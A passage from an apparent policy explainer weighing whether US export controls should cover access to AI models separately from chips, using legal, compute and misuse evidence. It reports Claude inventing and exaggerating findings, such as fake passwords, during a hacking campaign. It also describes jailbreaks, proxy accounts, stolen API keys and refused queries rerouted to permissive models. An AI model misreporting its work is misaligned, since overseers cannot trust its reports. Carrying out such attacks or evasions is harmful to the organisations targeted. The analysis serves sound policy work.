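# Should US policy treat access to AI models as a security risk separate from access to chips?

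## Chips, models and the rules that apply to each

The United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022, mainly to slow the development of military and surveillance AI in China. It has no settled rule on who abroad may use the AI models that American companies build with such chips. Model access means any way of getting a model's capabilities, from typing a question into a chat window to holding a complete copy. In June 2026 the government restricted foreign access for 18 days to two models made by Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. In November it deleted the only entry for AI models on its export control list, an entry it had never enforced.

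The policy dispute is over whether access to models is a security risk separate from access to chips. Chip controls address most of the danger if a rival needs a great many chips to do much with an American model. But if someone who owns no controlled chips can gain something dangerous by using, imitating or stealing a model, chip controls would not prevent that.

### What chips do and what weights are

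A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nearly all the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do thousands of those multiplications in parallel.

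*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. It notes that US regulators set their threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025. A single H100 chip running at a realistic 40% of its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so developers link tens of thousands of chips and train for months.

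Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a thousandth as many. The weights no longer change, and the chips read them from memory to compute an answer a word or so at a time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the model, though in practice an operator would use two servers of eight chips each. Those sixteen chips can answer many users at once. Whoever obtains the weights gets the product of the training run without repeating it.

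Having many chips still matters after training, though, because serving millions of customers, or keeping thousands of AI agents at work on research, requires running many copies of the model. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who expects computing power to decide the contest with China, says that larger training runs, more experiments and wider deployment all depend on it. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best Chinese ones.

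### From a chat window to a download

Developers release models on very different terms, and each step from a chat window towards a free download hands the user more control.

Most people use AI models through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests over the internet. (Below, "API access" covers both.) The request goes to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The provider can check each request. The model may decline it, or it may be blocked by a classifier, a smaller separate program trained to recognise, for example, requests about pathogens. The provider can also close an account or block a country, although some users will get around these measures with a virtual private network or a reseller's account. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their text, which limits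 what it can investigate later.

Some providers also offer fine-tuning. The customer uploads example questions and answers, the provider trains the model further on them, and the altered weights stay on the provider's servers. The customer gains some influence over how the model behaves, and the right examples can change what it refuses.

Large firms and governments often want a model inside their own cloud account, next to their data. A cloud operator such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft then runs a private, isolated copy, and the customer can use the model but not read its weights. In many such arrangements the developer sees billing figures but not the prompts or responses, so either the cloud operator watches for misuse or no one does. If the copy sits on a network with no outside connection, as some defence customers require, the developer cannot switch it off without the customer's help.

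Having the weights is a bigger change than any of these. A holder with enough chips can run the model unobserved, train away its refusals and give copies to others. Licensed and stolen weights give the holder nearly the same technical abilities. A developer can sue a licensee who breaks the contract, but it has no way to get the weights back.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no list of who has a copy.

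| Form of access | What the provider can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Account, apparent location, requests and answers | One answer, one user, a whole country | All further use, at once |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | The same, plus the training examples | The examples, or any later request | The tuned model |
| Private copy on a customer's cloud | Often only the volume of use | The customer, before deployment | The service, with the cloud operator's cooperation |
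| The weights themselves | Nothing, unless a contract allows audits | The original transfer | Nothing in practice |
| Published weights | Download counts at most | Nothing after publication | Nothing, though it can keep back the next version |

Even at the top of the table, the user keeps every answer already received.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls civilian goods with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces. The EAR include a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Computers that contain these chips fall under 4A090.

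Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications under a published policy, which may be a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, which in effect means refusal. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, in many cases even goods that are not on the control list.

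These duties still apply after an item leaves the United States. Sending a controlled chip from Malaysia to China is a "reexport", and passing it from one Malaysian company to another is a "transfer (in-country)". Either can require an American licence. BIS also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that claim, the chip controls would have little effect, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan.

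An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, and the employer may need a licence.

BIS normally changes its requirements by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending a single company an is-informed letter. The letter notifies the company that certain exports now need a licence, and the requirement binds that company immediately. In August 2022, Nvidia learned through such a letter that it could no longer send its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, some weeks before BIS published a rule.

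### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued that public rule on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced computing chips and computers, equipment for making semiconductors, and items for supercomputers (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia responded by making versions for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower links between chips, which put them just under the limits. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the limits so that slower links no longer kept a chip under them.

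Since the 2023 changes took effect that November, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a licence for these chips even when it receives them in a third country. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In December 2024 BIS added certain high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This is the fast memory beside the processor that feeds it the weights.

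The broadest version of the policy was never put into practice. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a chip licensing system covering most of the world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on chips like Nvidia's H200, moving exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The H200 matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory. Some of the licence conditions concern models. According to Fenwick, another law firm, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not pass weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed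 to BIS, or give prohibited users remote access to the resulting algorithm. So a chip licence can already govern a model trained on the licensed chips, but not one that an American company trained in the United States.

Critics doubted that the sales would achieve what the administration wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200s would help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power without changing China's drive to replace American chips. It also judged that the licence conditions would be hard to audit once the chips were in China.

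### The rental gap

All these rules concerned the delivery of chips, so a Chinese company could still use chips it was barred from buying by renting access to them through the cloud. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Center for a New American Security's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) pointed out this gap within months of the first chip rule.

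By 2026, Chinese companies were renting advanced chips abroad on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips at a Japanese provider. Both were legal. Tan also gives reasons why Washington might have left this gap open deliberately. American cloud companies kept the business, US intelligence agencies could perhaps learn something about Chinese AI work, and the threat to cut off access remained useful as leverage as long as it wasn't carried out. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told a Senate committee on December 3 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He also said there was "largely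 no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which is roughly what supporters of closing the gap argued.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS closed most of it with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public is still commenting. The bureau's press release (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

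Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. BIS decides applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers only after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get the licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

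Data centres that were already serving these customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and gives January 19, 2027 as the comment deadline.

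A volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold. The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would total about 45 times the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because the count covers "linked" data centres that share their resources as one, according to Morrison Foerster.

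No company could build a competitive frontier model from scratch while staying below the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, the 760 H100s it allows would take about a year to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed to train a model like GPT-4, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The same chips could run 47 copies of the trillion-weight model described earlier, at sixteen chips a copy. BIS says it chose a level of computing power that can serve for "training or running" advanced models, but a renter who already has good weights could do a lot without reaching it.

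To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Department followed on November 23 by adding seven companies in the region to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

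Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, estimates that the American lead over China in computing power would be twelvefold in 2027, instead of sixfold, if Washington policed remote access and smuggling and revoked the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks a muddled middle course is more likely, but the projection suggests that chip controls could still achieve more.

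### What the chip rules leave out

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Although its text refers to data centres "wherever located", the duty applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred abroad, which excludes a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia. Tan warned in May that a rule covering only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips already runs through the United States. The centre believes that most of that share is ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed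 the House of Representatives, would let BIS regulate these rentals too by counting remote access to computing power as an export.

Even with that bill in force, the law would regulate the supply of computing power, which is separate from the supply of models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Meanwhile, a person in Shanghai who reaches an American model through a reseller rents no chips and stays far below the 12,000,000-unit threshold. It is unsettled whether such use counts as an export, though BIS's past opinions on software that stays on an American server suggest that it does not.

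An article in Foreign Policy (2023) argued that people barred from buying AI chips could smuggle them, rent computing power, or skip training and acquire a dangerous model by theft or from an open release. Three years later, the United States has rules against smuggling and most such rentals. Its controls now cover chips in foreign data centres and the people who use them remotely. The open question is whether the use of a model needs a separate rule.

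## What would make model access a separate risk

The case for adding a rule on models to the rules on chips rests on five premises:

1. Some AI models give their users abilities that matter to national security.
2. Access to such a model delivers those abilities to people who have no controlled chips.
3. The chip rules do not already prevent this.
4. The United States can in practice deny the access.
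5. Denying it gains the United States more than it costs.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a risk. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to justify a rule, because a government can be right that foreign use of a model is dangerous and still have no worthwhile response. All five have to be true of the same kind of access and the same users. For example, if hackers gain a lot from using a model through a chat window, that is weak evidence about whether developers should need a licence to publish weights.

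### The premises one by one

The usual example for premise 1 is Anthropic's model Mythos. Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China* (2026) recounts Anthropic's claim that Mythos has found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In a June 10, 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it the "emblematic example" of the danger from frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

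Premise 1 depends on a model's marginal risk, the harm a person can do with it beyond what the best available alternative would already allow. The premise fails for any model, however impressive, whose dangerous abilities people can get elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument itself within days of the essay, after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a reported jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals). According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew of and which were also present in public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

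*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the results people get from a model depend heavily on their skill and on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and breaks a job into steps. It also says that some open-weight models now come close to frontier systems on cyber benchmarks, although closed models keep an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

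Premise 2 is true almost by definition for someone who only wants a model's answers, because the provider supplies the chips along with the model. It would be false for an ability that users can exploit only with many chips of their own. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is partly like that. The queries run on the American developer's chips, but the copier needs chips, which may be rented, to train and run the new model. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that renting American chips outside China can support distillation and free scarce Chinese chips for other work. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models.

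Premise 3 is a claim about the law, so Congress or BIS could make it false. For now it is true of most uses. BIS describes its November rule as a measure on remote access to "chips and servers". American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, an overview from July 2026, lists four bills before Congress, three of which deal with chips or the equipment for making them. The fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, covers remote access to restricted technologies in general. But BIS has since taken model weights off its control list, so the bill alone would probably not restrict the use of a model.

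Premise 4 holds only if denial works against the users who worry the government, though it need not work perfectly. The premise fails if those users can easily regain access or download something nearly as good. Proxy accounts have been central to distillation campaigns, according to Just Security, and Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos. An intelligence service can easily pay for proxies, while an ordinary software firm may not bother, so a block could fall mainly on harmless customers. Several layers of control would take more effort to get round than one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining thresholds on computing power, limits on which queries a model will answer, at what scale and for whom, and identity checks in the cloud.

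Premise 5 is that denying access does more good than harm. American Action Forum concludes from the Cold War that export controls tend to slow a rival rather than stop it. The benefit is therefore a delay, during which defenders might, for instance, repair flaws before attackers find them. The harms include losing customers and prompting allies to look for other suppliers. If the delay lasts only weeks, or if foreign users move to Chinese models in large numbers, premise 5 could be false even if the other four are true.

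### Chips to run a model and chips to train one

Whether someone without controlled chips can do much with a model depends partly on how much computing it takes to run the model. A rough estimate can use the H100 chips and trillion-weight model described earlier, with the chips again running at 40% of peak speed and the model using every weight for every token. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, and processing one takes about two operations per weight, or about two trillion operations.

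Running one copy of the model takes sixteen chips, mostly for their memory, whereas the number needed for training depends on how fast they do arithmetic. One chip performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so finishing a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time takes about 32,500 chips, about 2,000 times as many as running one copy.

The sixteen chips can together process about 3,200 tokens a second. That gives the following figures for larger uses:

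| Use | H100 chips | Copies of the model the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 16 | 1 |
| The threshold in the November 2026 rule | 760 | 47 |
| 10,000 agents working day and night, at 50 tokens a second each | 2,500 | 160 |
| 100 million people, at 5,000 tokens a day each | 29,000 | 1,800 |
| Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days | 32,500 | 2,000 |

The figures for agents and people could be several times too high or too low. Chips serving users often run well below 40% utilization because they are waiting for data from memory, and demand has peaks. On the other hand, many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic.

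Serving a model to a large population takes about as many chips as training it did. Someone with stolen weights and sixteen chips could run about 60 agents, which may be enough to break into a power company's network. But a government would need the weights and tens of thousands of chips to use the model across its country's factories, offices and armed forces.

Model weights partly substitute for chips, because having them saves the holder the chips and months that training would take. But weights also complement chips, because they make every chip the holder owns more useful. A rival with 32,500 chips could run 2,000 copies of a stolen model on the first day, instead of spending three months training its own. So if Washington lets more chips reach China, the theft of an American model becomes more damaging, and the case for guarding the weights gets stronger.

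API customers, by contrast, use the provider's chips along with the model, so only the provider's limits and their own budgets cap how much they can do.

Thresholds on computing power are a poor way to catch this kind of use because BIS has set them with large projects in mind. The abandoned 2025 framework gave each country in its middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That many chips could complete the training run above in about two months. The November threshold is much lower, but the chips it allows can still process about 13 billion tokens a day.

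In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through 16 million exchanges. If these averaged 2,000 tokens each, 760 chips could have handled them in two and a half days. So even if BIS counted a model's answers as computing power supplied to the customer, a campaign of that size spread over a few weeks would stay under the threshold. A hacker may need only one good answer, which would take far less computing power.

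### Three senses of "separate"

People who call model access a separate risk can mean three different things. It is a separate cause of harm if changing who can use a model changes how much harm people can do while everyone's access to chips stays the same. It is legally separate if the law has a distinct category for it. It is a separate agency task if some office has the duty and the staff to oversee it.

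The United States had an export-control entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced it and deleted it in November. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding by letter who could use two particular models, without publishing the legal basis.

Model access can also cause harm that officials address through rules on something else. The chip rule for H200s, for example, includes licence conditions that limit who may receive weights trained on them. Governments can also oversee models without treating foreign users as the problem. RUSI notes that published law lets the European Union's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them.

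Evidence about hacking or biological weapons can therefore establish a separate cause of harm without settling whether models need their own legal category or their own government office. The need for a legal category depends on how much existing law can cover, and the need for an office depends on which parts of government have the expertise.

### Five hard cases

A Chinese firm can pay for API access to an American model without owning or receiving any controlled chips. If it uses the model to look for flaws in another country's power grid, the harm comes from model access alone. The developer can close the account, but the firm could return through a reseller. The argument for separate treatment is strongest in cases like this, but the law is unclear. Rozenshtein observes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software hosted online.

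Suppose the same firm rents American chips in Malaysia and runs an open-weight model on them. A control on model access would be useless, because anyone can download the weights, and a Chinese company may have made them. Only a rule on chips can help. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group on AI policy, and signatories from three other organisations asked the Senate in February to close this route. They cited iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions for human rights violations, which had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users. The firm can still rent chips below the November threshold.

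A foreign engineer at an AI company in San Francisco may work with model weights on chips that her employer owns legally. If the weights were on the control list, giving her access would be a deemed export unless she was a permanent resident. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law but warns that controlling them could shut out researchers the company needs to fix the flaws that worry the government.

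*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70%, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers out of their own companies' models. That conclusion is overstated, because many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. There is a real danger that an employee, American or foreign, will copy the weights and leave with them, so limits on what any one employee can copy would protect the company better than a rule based on nationality.

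An American citizen in Ohio could ask a model for help making a pathogen. He would need no controlled chips, and he could do as much harm as any foreign user. But export law would not apply, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. Measures that cover every user, such as refusals, classifiers and identity checks, could stop him, as could ordinary criminal law. So premises 1 to 3 can all be true without supporting an export control.

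The last case is a thief who has sixteen chips and a stolen copy of the weights. No provider can monitor or stop someone who holds the weights, so the government could have denied access only before the theft. Having so few chips limits what the thief can do alone, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the thief could sell a copy to someone with ten thousand chips.

### Who disputes which premise

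Most participants in this debate accept premise 1 for at least some models. They disagree about the other premises, and their positions fall roughly into four groups.

Supporters of separate access controls, including Chatham House, accept all five premises. Chatham House wants governments to restrict who can query advanced models as well as who can buy chips. It argues mainly that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so hardware controls become less effective over time. The Trump administration acted on this view for 18 days in June but did not make it a standing policy.

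Another group would put chips first and mainly disputes premise 2. In April the White House accused China and others of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded by asking the White House to bar exports of advanced chips. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, argued that China could not effectively replicate American capabilities without such chips, Defense One reports. His argument is strong for a company that wants to build a copy and serve it to millions of people, but weak for a hacker who needs only the original model's replies. Feith (2026) also emphasized chips in Senate testimony in June, citing Mythos as proof of what was at stake and then turning to smuggled chips and loopholes in export controls.

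A policy that puts chips first can also control models. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier urged BIS to restrict exports of closed model weights as well as chips, according to a notice by the group's MacKenzie. In *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*, the group also says the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary cases, but criticises the June order for lacking a clear, rules-based process.

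Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They grant that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed, but they reject premises 4 and 5. They argue that denying access does not preserve a lead and shows other countries that depending on American AI is risky. They note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed under the chip controls. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

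A fourth group wants safety rules for all users, whatever their nationality. They can accept every claim about danger and still object to an export control, because they doubt that citizenship is a good guide to who is dangerous. In his June essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compares this testing to aircraft certification, and that under his proposal a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. Amodei has a commercial interest in such rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

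Rozenshtein, who has no such stake, reaches a related conclusion on legal grounds. He argues that if the US government intends to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress must first set standards and a process. RUSI adds the practical details such a law would have to settle: who decides which users get which level of access, what published criteria apply, and how users can appeal a decision that goes against them.

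Some organisations belong to more than one group. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic left ITI, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, in September 2026 because ITI opposed adding three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. Anthropic therefore supports both tighter hardware controls and safety rules for its own models.

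## Using a model to do harm

The simplest way for model access to become a security risk is for a hostile user to open an account and ask for help. The provider supplies the chips, so the hard part is determining whether the model lets that user do more harm than the best alternative would (premise 1). Researchers can test this in biology by giving a model to some volunteers and not to others. For hacking, most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports on their own customers and from tests in which a model works alone.

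### Marginal risk and how to measure it

Take one group of users and one kind of harm. Let *H*(model) be the harm to expect if they can use the model in question, *H*(next) the harm to expect if they have to use the best alternative, and *H*(none) the harm to expect if they have no AI at all. Then:

- uplift = *H*(model) − *H*(none)
- marginal risk = *H*(model) − *H*(next)

AI companies usually report uplift. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) compares the harm that attackers did with AI to the harm they would have done without it. But users who lose access to one model will turn to the next best alternative, so a rule on access can remove only the marginal risk, which is the extra harm they could do with that model compared with the alternative.

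A trial with three groups could measure both uplift and marginal risk. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 5 complete a dangerous task with only a search engine, 20 with a free downloadable model and 23 with the best American model. The American model's uplift is 18 percentage points over the search engine, and its marginal risk is 3 points over the free model. A perfectly enforced ban on foreign use would prevent 3 successes rather than 18, because users could switch to the free model.

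A user's best alternative to a blocked model depends on what else the government blocks. If it blocks only one company's model, users can switch to a competitor's, which is why Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 in June. If it blocks every closed American model, users have only open-weight and foreign models left. So each model's marginal risk can be close to zero even when the marginal risk of all of them together is large.

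### Biology in trials and in practice

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based, biosecurity-related tasks. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

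Making a pathogen also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on the subject. In the summer of 2025, researchers had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

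The trial's result was close to null, but it isn't strong evidence of no effect, because so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The two studies are compatible if models help novices more with knowledge than with hands-on work. Both studies measured uplift by comparing models with the internet alone. The marginal risk of any single model could be much smaller.

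The laboratory trial also used models that are now well over a year old. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that it cannot give the same assurance about its current ones. It therefore set tighter limits on biological questions when it launched Fable 5.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. One researcher, in a region where Anthropic does not offer its service, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers had limited this work to two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, a stronger model, Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant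 application on how pox viruses evade the immune system.

In a third case, a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, sent the questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Its customers evidently preferred Claude, but they had an alternative for the requests that worried Anthropic most.

### Hacking campaigns run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets were technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90%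 of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let others check its account, and some doubted that the attackers had got so much more out of Claude than ordinary users do. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of hacking techniques, now lists the campaign and attributes it to a "likely" Chinese group, but its entry appears to be based on Anthropic's account.

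The September 2026 report answers part of the complaint by listing technical traces for several cases. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes, among others, these operations:

| Operators | Targets | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic links to the state group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European governments and drone makers | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
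| A Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched security products for unknown flaws; one workflow produced more than a dozen candidates in a month |
| Criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company | In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies in 34 hours |
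| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped write an attack that worked on at least four websites |

The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use an account. He needed neither chips nor a paid subscription, because Anthropic did the computing on its servers and billed the customers whose keys he used. This is very direct evidence for premise 2.

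The cases are weaker evidence on marginal risk. Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had seen, only Anthropic can read the conversations, and nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with another model. A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill but for how well they set AI agents to work on the stages of an attack. That ability would carry over to a rival model.

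Other companies' reports suggest what attackers could do without American models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods but were not gaining new ones. A month later, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that got its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. A ban on foreign use of American models would not have stopped that malware.

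### Tests of the strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious hacking through Fable or Mythos in the period it reviewed. All the operations in its report used the cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Most evidence of misuse therefore comes from models with close substitutes, and the claim that a model offers something unique is based on laboratory tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one such test on Mythos Preview, the first of the series, in April 2026. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The six-step gap understates Mythos's advantage because an attacker needs to complete the whole sequence, which no available alternative could do. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders,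 so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. When the company had its models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In July, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

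OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic may like being known for powerful models as they prepare to sell shares to the public, but the British institute, which had no such motive, found a clear jump.

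### How much the chips contributed to the factoring records

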